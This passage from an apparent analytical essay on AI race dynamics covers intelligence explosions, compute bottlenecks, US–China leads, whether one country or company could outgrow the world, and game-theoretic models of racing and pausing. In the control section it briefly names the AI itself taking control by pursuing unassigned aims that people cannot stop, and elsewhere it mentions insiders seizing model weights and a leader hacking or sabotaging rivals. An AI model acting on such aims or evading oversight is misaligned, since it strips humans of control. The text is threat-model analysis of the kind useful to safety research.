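- Leaks and spying depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo is sure this would help the leader but unsure whether it would help enough.
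- A small organization can take control of a large one. He imagines a company gaining power over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism rather than defeating it in a war.

Kokotajlo had borrowed the description of a faster Industrial Revolution from Paul Christiano, who agreed that a major country could pull far ahead but doubted that a company could. The table partly supports that doubt. With 30% of the discoveries, the leader is 300 ideas ahead after three years, and at that rate it would need more than 11 years to get 900 ahead. Kokotajlo's 30% seems enough only if the leader's ideas also help it find new ones faster than its rivals can.

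### An intelligence explosion inside one company

A company that ran AI researchers could greatly increase its share of the world's research without hiring anyone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run 20 million of them, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that each AI researcher uses about 500,000. The second figure comes from a test of AI research skills, in which models used that many tokens on tasks that gave them up to eight hours, roughly a working day.

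The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a top human researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. If so, the first company to build one would briefly have most of the world's AI research labor. Rivals with similar numbers of chips would regain their share once their own models were good enough, so whether the leader stayed ahead would depend largely on how much it achieved before then.

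This depends on a number called the returns to research effort, or r. It says how many times the quality of AI software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. Chan and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- If r is below 1, each round of improvement brings a smaller one, and progress fades.
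- If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate.
- If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

In their model, software quality A improves at the rate

dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio λ/β is r. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, that is, r is above 1.

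Estimates of r from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging them gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress after 17 months would be more than ten times faster than today. But the estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the uncertainty range includes values of r below 1.

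Suppose these numbers apply to two companies that have equally many chips and share nothing, and that one is 4.5 months behind the other. When the leader automates its research, its software is twice as good as the follower's. Seventeen months later, the follower is still 4.5 months behind, but the leader's software is about 30 times as good as the follower's.

So Kokotajlo's correction is much less reassuring if an intelligence explosion happens inside one company. His argument relied on public research, which speeds up rivals as well as the leader. A company that makes nearly all of its own progress speeds up without giving its rivals the same boost.

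### How the explosion might end

The philosopher Toby Ord agrees in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. But he argues that the usual equations make the most extreme kind of growth look too easy. When λ is bigger than β, the equation above predicts infinitely good software by a definite date. Hardly anyone expects that, and Ord shows where the equation goes wrong.

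In the equation, every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In reality, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can improve anything. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If the first round takes six months, the next three, the next one and a half, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. But if every round takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and the total improvement from 12 finite improvements is finite.

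Growth can still be faster than exponential under these conditions, but not infinite. Ord finds it plausible that progress would first speed up as AI replaced slower human researchers, then settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time could not get shorter, and then level off as AI approached a ceiling. That ceiling might come from the hardware, the training data or the basic design of today's AI, and could be far below the limits of intelligence.

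For two companies following this path a few months apart, the ratio between their capabilities would grow during the first phase and stay constant during the second. In the last phase it would shrink, because the leader would slow down before the follower did. The leader would be far superior for a time and then lose that advantage, unless it had already used it to stop the follower. Ord adds that explosions need not all end at the same level, so a follower that started from a worse design might never catch up.

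Chan and colleagues point out that training a leading model can currently take three months or more. A rival three months behind could be only one generation behind. If companies learned to improve a model continually without retraining it, that rival could be many generations behind.

### What could hold the leader back

Chips may be the biggest obstacle to an intelligence explosion. If a company had millions of AI researchers but only enough chips for ten large experiments a month, most of the researchers would have to wait. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this using estimates of staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

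Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. Above 1, researchers, whether human or AI, can largely make up for it by planning experiments better. Below 1, computing eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. In a model that counts only the total amount of research computing, Whitfill and Wu got 2.58. When they assumed that experiments have to grow along with the biggest models, they got −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

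In that second case, software alone could produce an explosion only if new ideas got easier to find as AI advanced. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, since human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. Their data can't show which model is right, because they had just 27 observations and had to assume that every company spent a third as much computing on research as on training every year.

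If progress depends mainly on the number of researchers, the first company with a good enough AI researcher could pull far ahead of everyone else. If it depends mainly on large experiments, whoever has the most chips has the advantage. That would help the United States against China, but it wouldn't help one American company against another with as many chips.

Another way to judge the danger is by how much AI speeds up research today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more on that index than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

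Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect at 9% for each point. Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points, and a 9% increase for each point compounds to about that much. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit, so the real figure may be well below 9%, but they also think the effect is growing. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

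A newer estimate is closer to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) calculates separate returns for making AI more capable and for making it cheaper to run. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion to happen. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion could therefore be close or impossible. If something prevents it, the most likely cause is that running large numbers of AI researchers doesn't get cheaper fast enough.

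Ord is more skeptical of an intelligence explosion than his mathematics might suggest. He told Rob Wiblin (2026) in July that self-improving AI probably won't cause one, although he considers the possibility credible. He also doubts that a superintelligence trained in a data center would immediately be good at everything. He compares it to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. It might learn much faster than other new employees but still need between six months and 20 years, depending on the job, to match people with decades of experience. A follower could use that time to catch up.

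That argument works well for running Apple, one of Ord's examples. It is weaker for AI research, where a system can change some code and see within hours whether the change worked. Two members of Cunningham's group, writing for the AI-testing organization METR (2026), list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and chips, but say the evidence for each is not overwhelming. The feedback loop already exists but probably isn't strong enough yet to keep accelerating by itself, and nobody has shown that it will stay too weak to do so.

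### How long leads have lasted

Leads among American companies are now very short. In autumn 2026, first place on the Intelligence Index passed from Anthropic to Google and back within three weeks.

The lead can change hands often even when followers aren't catching up. If two companies improve at the same speed and each releases a model every four months, with their releases two months apart, first place changes hands every two months. But the changes do limit how far ahead any company can be. A company in the middle of a private intelligence explosion could release models that nobody overtook, but so far every leader has been overtaken.

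China's lag is only slightly longer. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis that found open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. The two estimates measure different things because not all open-weight models are Chinese, though the best ones are.

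China is much further behind in computing. According to Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies around 10%. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, had only about 7% as much computing capacity as the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

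Comparing two sites can be misleading, because China could build many medium-sized data centers instead of one huge one. But the national totals also show a gap of seven to one. Surprisingly, such a big difference in computing produces a lag of only a few months.

Part of the explanation is that American companies compete with each other and use many of their chips to serve customers. But if four American companies shared the 70% equally, each would still have more than all Chinese companies combined, so Chinese laboratories must also be getting good results from fewer chips, partly because they can learn from what American companies have already done.

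The gap in chips could matter more than it does now if AI takes over most research, because AI researchers need chips for every hour of work and human researchers don't. A country with seven times the computing power could then run seven times as many equally efficient AI researchers, assuming both countries used all their chips for this and left none for experiments or customers.

### Copying and leaks

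A follower can learn from a leader's model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to make much smaller models better at reasoning.

The same method works on a rival's model. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has long wanted tighter restrictions on Chinese AI companies, so it had a reason to publicize this. Still, a company that sells access to its model can't easily stop customers from saving its answers.

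Sometimes a follower needs only to know that something is possible. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well.

A model trained only on another model's answers will usually be worse than the original, so distillation brings a follower closer to the leader but not ahead. The follower also needs enough chips to run the copied model. Distillation also depends on access to the leader's model, so it would end if the leader stopped selling its best model, although theft and employees changing jobs would still spread the leader's methods.

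But a leader that kept its best model to itself would give up money it needs for chips, and Kokotajlo lists this as a reason a secretive project might fall behind. A company like Anthropic, which has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, would find it very hard to stop selling access to its best models. A government project paid for by taxes could keep its models secret for much longer.

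### What companies keep to themselves

Public rankings could miss a growing lead if the leader were using a much better model internally. A chart OpenAI published in September 2026 gives some evidence of how large this hidden gap is. The typical amount its researchers spent on AI coding agents rose from about $150 a day in July to around $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers had the model a month or two before the public did.

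Anthropic had a similar gap in the spring. In April 2026 it described Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organizations. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. These are only two cases, and employees may have used early versions sooner.

A month or two is short compared with China's lag but long compared with the few weeks for which any company has recently kept first place, so nobody outside the companies can be sure which of them is ahead. Ord told Wiblin that he couldn't rule out that an explosion had already happened in secret, though he thought it unlikely.

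Outsiders might not find out quickly whether the leader's advantage is growing. Chan and colleagues say current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI companies' use of their own models for research or don't specify what companies must report. They want companies to tell governments how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their software is improving.

### Two uneven powers

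Kahl expects neither the United States nor China to win outright. He divides the competition into separate areas, as in his and Mitre's list of five races, and a lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would keep the best models and sell the most advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread cheaper, slightly weaker AI around the world and do better at putting it into machines.

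Kahl thought this had become more likely in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful AI chip. China could then have enough computing power to stay close behind but not enough to overtake. The evidence from 2026 mostly fits his forecast. Chinese models are still months behind but good enough for most everyday work, and the gap in computing power remains large.

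The best argument against Kahl is that his areas are separate only as long as people do most of the research. A company that is good at language models has to hire different engineers to build robots. But a sufficiently capable AI could work on robots, chips and weapons as well as on its own successor. America's lead in models and computing would then spread into the areas where Kahl expects China to do well.

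At the growth rates Chan and colleagues use, the leader's advantage could grow quickly. A rival seven months behind would start with software about a third as good as the leader's. Seventeen months later, the leader's software would be about 70 times as good as the rival's, even if both had the same number of chips. China has far fewer chips than the United States. But the United States would still need factories to turn better designs into working machines, and China has more factories.

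Kahl's forecast is more convincing for the next year or two than for a world in which AI does all the research. The measured feedback is still too weak to drive an explosion, and American leads are not visibly growing. But China could remain exactly seven months behind throughout an explosion, so the gap between what the leader's AI and China's AI can do would be a better sign of one than the number of months China trails.

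## Whether the leader could outgrow the rest of the world economically

A country far ahead in AI could also pull ahead economically, so it might not need to threaten anyone. The AI researcher Tom Davidson explores this idea in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If the leader grew until it produced more than 99% of the world's output, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Davidson calls the argument speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

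### Growth that speeds up

Modern economies have grown roughly exponentially, meaning by about the same percentage each year. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, both get richer but their relative sizes stay the same. The same would be true if AI raised both rates to 30%. For the bigger economy to outgrow the smaller one, it has to grow at a faster rate.

Davidson thinks the leader could outgrow the rest of the world once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country can already spend its output on more machines, but it can't buy a bigger population. If machines could do everything workers do, the country could use its output to add labor too, which would produce still more output.

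*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains why growth would then keep accelerating. In standard models of growth through research, doubling every input more than doubles output, because a discovery made for one factory can be used in a second at no extra cost. Slow workforce growth normally limits this process, but it wouldn't if AI could replace workers.

Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

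Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the economy's current size, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. If k is 0.001 and two economies start at sizes 60 and 40, the larger initially grows at 6% per period and the smaller at 4%.

| Periods | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger one's share |
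|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The smaller economy is always a little over eight periods behind, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. Davidson gives a more realistic example. If one country's economy is 50% bigger than another's and both grow by 3% a year, the smaller is about 14 years behind. If both later speed up until output doubles every two years, that 14-year lag equals seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as big.

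The equation predicts that the larger economy will become infinite before period 17, whereas real growth would run into limits on energy, materials or technology. It treats output as a single substance, although an economy needs roads, chips and thousands of other things. It also leaves out trade, copying and war.

History gives the equation some support. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer argued that larger populations produce more ideas, and that better technology then supports more people. In 1800 the world had 900 million people, and the population was growing by about 0.6% a year. By 1960 it had 3 billion and was growing by 2% a year, so both numbers had more than tripled. Among societies with no contact, those that started with more people made faster technological progress. But population growth slowed after the 1960s as people became richer and had fewer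 children, so a trend like this can last thousands of years and then stop.

### Trade

Davidson's first objection to the argument is that countries trade. If two countries trade extensively, their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the countries that produce the other 75% could trade with each other and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output.

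Davidson thinks the United States could outgrow the rest of the world by leading in AI, much as Britain gained from leading the Industrial Revolution. By his figures, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. If that ratio also rose eightfold, the United States would produce over 70% of world output. By the same calculation, China, which now produces about 20% of world output, would produce two-thirds if it led instead.

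Much of Britain's rise came before the Industrial Revolution, which weakens the comparison. According to Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, Britain had about 1.1% of world output in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.1% in 1870. Between 1700 and 1870, the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's rose about 3.4-fold. The same increase would take the United States to about 53% of world output and China to only 46%.

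These numbers are rough. Broadberry (2020), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, warns that Maddison's figures for before 1870 contain a lot of "guesstimation". Britain never came close to producing half of world output, and a country that starts with 1% of it has much more room to multiply its share than one that starts with 25%.

A bloc of countries could reach half of world output more easily than a single country could. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to just over 50% at market exchange rates. The bloc's share is well below half after an adjustment for lower prices in poorer countries.

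### Foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows.

Davidson replies that the leader might accept this loss. Suppose the United States has more than half of world output and a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output by two-thirds. The United States would keep the same share and could still outgrow the others. Because it could survive without a deal, it could also demand trade terms that preserved its lead, or gradually reduce its dependence on trade. If output were doubling every year or faster, the lost production would soon come back.

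This reply assumes that everyone loses about equally. If the United States' output falls from 60 to 20 while the rest of the world's falls only from 40 to 30, the United States becomes the smaller economy. Whether that could happen depends on who controls the hardest steps in production, and several of those steps are outside the United States.

### Copying and production abroad

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. A country at the frontier has to discover new technologies, while those behind can copy them, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States for decades. Kremer makes the same point with Belgium, which is rich mainly because it uses other countries' inventions well. As long as technology can spread, even after a long delay, a bigger country need not grow faster than a small one.

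The leader would find it very hard to stop rivals from copying it. They can distill any model or take apart any robot it sells. They can also learn from an announcement alone, as DeepSeek seems to have done with OpenAI's o1.

AI would also spread technology by moving production abroad. Suppose American companies have by far the best AI. Their systems can design a new robot, but most of the world's factories and skilled workers are outside the United States. So an American company sells its AI's services to a German manufacturer, and the AI shows the workers how to make the robot with the machines they already have. Those robots then build the next generation, also in Germany. The output counts toward Germany's economy, and the German government can tax it.

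If only one American company had such AI, it could charge the manufacturer nearly everything the robots were worth. If several competed for the contract, the manufacturer might keep most of the gain. Washington could ban these sales, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese rivals.

A ban would make the United States poorer in the short run while increasing its share of the world economy. Davidson doubts that a country with competing companies and democratic values would choose this, especially if it meant shutting out other democracies. A small group that had seized power might choose it. Davidson thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China has since loosened those controls.

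### The precedent

The last objection is that a bloc would set a dangerous example by outgrowing everyone else. In a group of 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 could outgrow the other 49 by trading only with each other. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson suggests several reasons why they might start anyway. Some would take the risk, as people who stage coups do. AI might help the members make binding promises not to split again. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold the bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

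The second of those answers works only for a country, and a country is less likely than a bloc to have half of world output. The first would have to overcome a serious imbalance, because on Davidson's figures the United States makes up about half of the American-led bloc. Its allies would have good reason to worry about being next.

### Resources in space

A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured the rest might increase its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

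Expanding into space would make the leading country dominant only if it could take a larger share of the resources there than it already has of world output. If a country with 60% of world output collects 60% of the resources in space, its position relative to other countries hasn't changed. It might get more if the first to arrive could keep the others out, for example by using the first energy it captured to build more spacecraft. But other countries might anticipate this and try to stop it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids countries to claim territory in space, although no court could easily enforce it against a country so far ahead.

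Even if each country took a share of the solar system's resources proportional to its economic output, an existing lead could become permanent. Suppose better technology has given the United States 90% of world output, and it then takes 90% of the resources. Other countries would eventually catch up in technology once there was little left to discover, but the United States would keep its advantage because it would still hold most of the resources.

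Great wealth might not overcome nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times as big as Russia's and 1,000 times as big as North Korea's, yet the United States dominates neither. Davidson agreed that the essay should have addressed this, but replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which would probably allow the leader to remove the nuclear threat eventually.

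### A single company

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's useful mental work, but it would still need factories, robots and power plants.

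The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. (This is a rough figure, based on world output of about $100 trillion a year and four dollars of capital for each dollar of output.) No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that made more machines. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival's AI catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it doubles nine times:

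$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The company would then own more than everyone else combined. But the result depends almost entirely on how quickly the machines can copy themselves.

| Time to double | Company's capital after nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion |

Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI arrived, so he thought the company probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world. A government would also have strong reasons to step in, since so much industry could be turned to making weapons. In the company's favor, it would be better coordinated than a country and could more easily refuse sales that would help rivals copy it.

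Davidson revised part of this in a note that Forethought later added to the essay. He now thinks the calculation should start just after an intelligence explosion in software ends, rather than when AGI arrives. By then the company's AI would be much more capable and might design machines that copied themselves much faster. Davidson therefore thinks a company's chances are better than he first estimated, but that it still probably wouldn't outgrow the rest of the world.

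In a later discussion, he suggested that the most plausible version has a lead of about six months and about $250 billion of physical capital. The number of machines would double in about a month at first, and then faster. The speedup would have to be large, because reaching $400 trillion within six months takes almost 11 doublings, or one every 17 days on average.

### Whether a small head start is enough

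Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that even a small country, such as Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it began an intelligence explosion six months before anyone else, provided the others didn't attack or blockade it. He soon conceded that if the United States had more than ten times as much computing power, it would probably catch up fast, so he asked Davidson to suppose that it needed another six months anyway.

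Kokotajlo again argues mainly that copying happens at human speed. A rival's engineers may need months to take apart a new product and work out how to make it, and by then the product is obsolete. Spying would also get harder, since AI systems would do the secret work, leaving few humans to bribe.

Davidson answered that AI can speed up copying as well as invention, and questioned why it would help the inventor more when copying a machine is easier than inventing it. He said Germany might use Chinese AI, or American AI if the companies that own it are competing for customers. Kokotajlo said that other countries would not have comparable AI in time, and that a leader with superintelligence would probably find ways to slow them down.

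Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how long the industrial expansion would take. Davidson thinks AI progress could level off while countries still have years of factory building ahead of them, which would give the leader's rivals time to get equally good AI and catch up. Kokotajlo expects AI progress and industrial expansion to overlap, with the leader owning more than half of the world's useful capital before its rivals have good enough AI. He thinks there is a more than 5% but less than 50% chance that superintelligences could design and build something like self-copying microscopic machines within three months.

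Kokotajlo is right that human engineers could not keep up with a superintelligence. But his conclusion holds only if the six-month lead lasts through the speedup, and his earlier correction showed that a lead shrinks when most progress is public. It also requires suppliers such as ASML to cooperate or be replaceable. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy ASML, hack it or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson thinks working around ASML would take many months, and that ASML could wait and sell to the runner-up.

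### What most economists expect

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year. They also forecast growth in a world where, by 2030, AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even then, their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

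An economy growing at 3.5% a year takes 20 years to double. If the United States grew at that rate for 25 years while the rest of the world grew at 2.5%, the US share of world output would rise from 25% to only about 30%. Even at 7% growth, doubling takes ten years, and Davidson's argument depends on growth reaching about five times that rate.

The economists mentioned slow adoption, aging populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and factories. Some added that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. The survey closed before AI began doing a substantial share of the leading companies' own research, so its forecasts of AI progress may be out of date. But Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), who ran the survey, found that experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy and much less about when it would arrive, so faster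 AI progress alone would not settle the disagreement.

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gives the best explanation of why growth might speed up only slowly. Most products require many different tasks, and the slowest task limits output. If robots can build a house in an hour but a human inspector can approve only one house a day, the builder finishes one house a day. In one version of their model, automation continues its historical pattern, and growth is still only 2.5% in 2075. In an extreme version, where the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last human tasks.

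Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much faster result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other fields, and growth heads toward infinity within six years. They argue that slow tasks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. The simulation is simple, and it isn't independent support for Davidson's essay because he is one of the paper's four authors. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, since extra AI researchers can't help much if the work can't be usefully divided among them.

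The timing of full automation affects who would gain from a growth explosion, as well as whether one happens. If machines take over the last human tasks only around 2060, other countries will have had decades to copy the leader's robots and build their own. In Davidson's scenario, the leader outgrows the rest of the world only if growth explodes while its rivals are still months or years behind.

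## Who would control the first powerful systems

If the United States outgrew the rest of the world with the help of AI, it would still matter who in the United States decided what the AI did. It might be the president, the head of the company that trained it, or a few engineers with access to its parameters. If the AI had stopped following instructions, there might be no one in control of it.

### Building, owning, directing and benefiting

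Suppose a company trains the first superintelligence. Its researchers built the system, its shareholders own it, and its chief executive decides what it works on, but the people who benefit most might be patients in Brazil whose disease the system cures.

The roles of building, owning and directing a system are easier to separate for AI than for a factory, because a model's parameters are a file. A spy who copies the file can direct a copy of the AI without having built or owned the original. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone with enough chips can do the same. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Fable 5, although Anthropic had built the model and owned it.

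Legal authority does not guarantee control either. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, which it had the legal right to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board could not enforce its decision because it needed the staff. If an AI could do the staff's work, their threat to resign would have little effect, and whoever held the system's passwords could ignore both the staff and the board.

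### The candidates

Company leaders start in the strongest position. They choose what a model learns and what it will refuse to do, and they can use it before outsiders know it exists. They face some internal checks. At OpenAI, a safety advisory group can review decisions about the company's models, and a board committee can oversee them. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that these bodies "may" do so, which leaves leaders a lot of discretion.

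A small group of insiders could take control of a system without the chief executive's knowledge if they could copy its parameters or tamper with its training. The more secret a project is, the fewer people can notice such a takeover.

The home government can overrule a company, as the June order showed. But directing a system that only the company's staff understand is much harder than forbidding something, so the government would probably need their help. Government control would also be very different under a president acting alone than under one whom Congress and the courts could stop.

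A coalition of countries could build or supervise the first system. Rendall and colleagues describe proposals for an international agency, or for a single international project modeled on the 1940s plans to control atomic energy. They warn that these proposals face some of the obstacles that defeated the atomic energy plans.

Control could also spread to many users, through open-weight models or competition between sellers. This would give the most people a say, but not equal power, because someone with a million chips can run far more copies of an open-weight model than someone with a laptop. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model if it turns out to be dangerous.

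The last candidate is the AI itself. It would be in control if it pursued aims nobody had given it and people could not stop it.

### How racing affects who gets there

A race to superintelligence favors the candidates who can pay for the chips, and it may also favor those who worry least about safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models the second concern mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

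A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − E if a rival's AI works, where E measures how much the team minds losing. A team with E = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with E = 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of the n teams then chooses

s = μ / (E × n)

or complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. A team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win, but if it would have won anyway, it has only made a disaster more likely. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

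The table shows the chance of a disaster in the model when μ is 2, which means differences in capability can count up to twice as much as differences in safety.

| Teams | How much they mind losing (E) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
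| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more rivals, more hostility and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of hostility, E, up to a maximum of 1. If E is 1 and the leader is only 0.2 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

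This is worrying because AI companies can see from public rankings roughly how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

Adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ at 5 and E at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

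The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, all teams dislike one another equally, and no government can intervene. In the simplest version, the teams also end up equally careless, so the most capable one wins. Real developers disagree about the danger, which gives the optimists an advantage.

Rendall and colleagues connect this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors determines the outcome because any one of them can go ahead alone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead, even when none of them is reckless or malicious.

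### When a country would rather pause

In Armstrong's model, every team's payoff from a disaster is 0, which is no worse than losing to a rival when E is 1. That assumption is strange if the disaster could be human extinction. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest.

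The model has two countries, and each either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, while pausing carries none. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing if W is 1 and does as well as the winner if W is 0. In a catastrophe, each country loses C, which can be much greater than 1.

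If both countries make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−D/σ))

Here D is the frontrunner's advantage, σ is the uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Two equal countries have a 50% chance each. The frontrunner's chance is 73% if D/σ is 1 and 88% if it is 2.

Racing while the other country pauses raises a country's chance of winning, for example from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1. Whether racing is worth the risk depends on C. The table shows the average result for two equal countries when W is 1.

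| What the countries do | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 each | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| Only one races | 0.57 for the racer, 0.06 for the other | 0.45 for the racer, −0.06 for the other | −0.53 for the racer, −1.04 for the other |
| Both race | 0.28 each | 0.13 each | −1.08 each |

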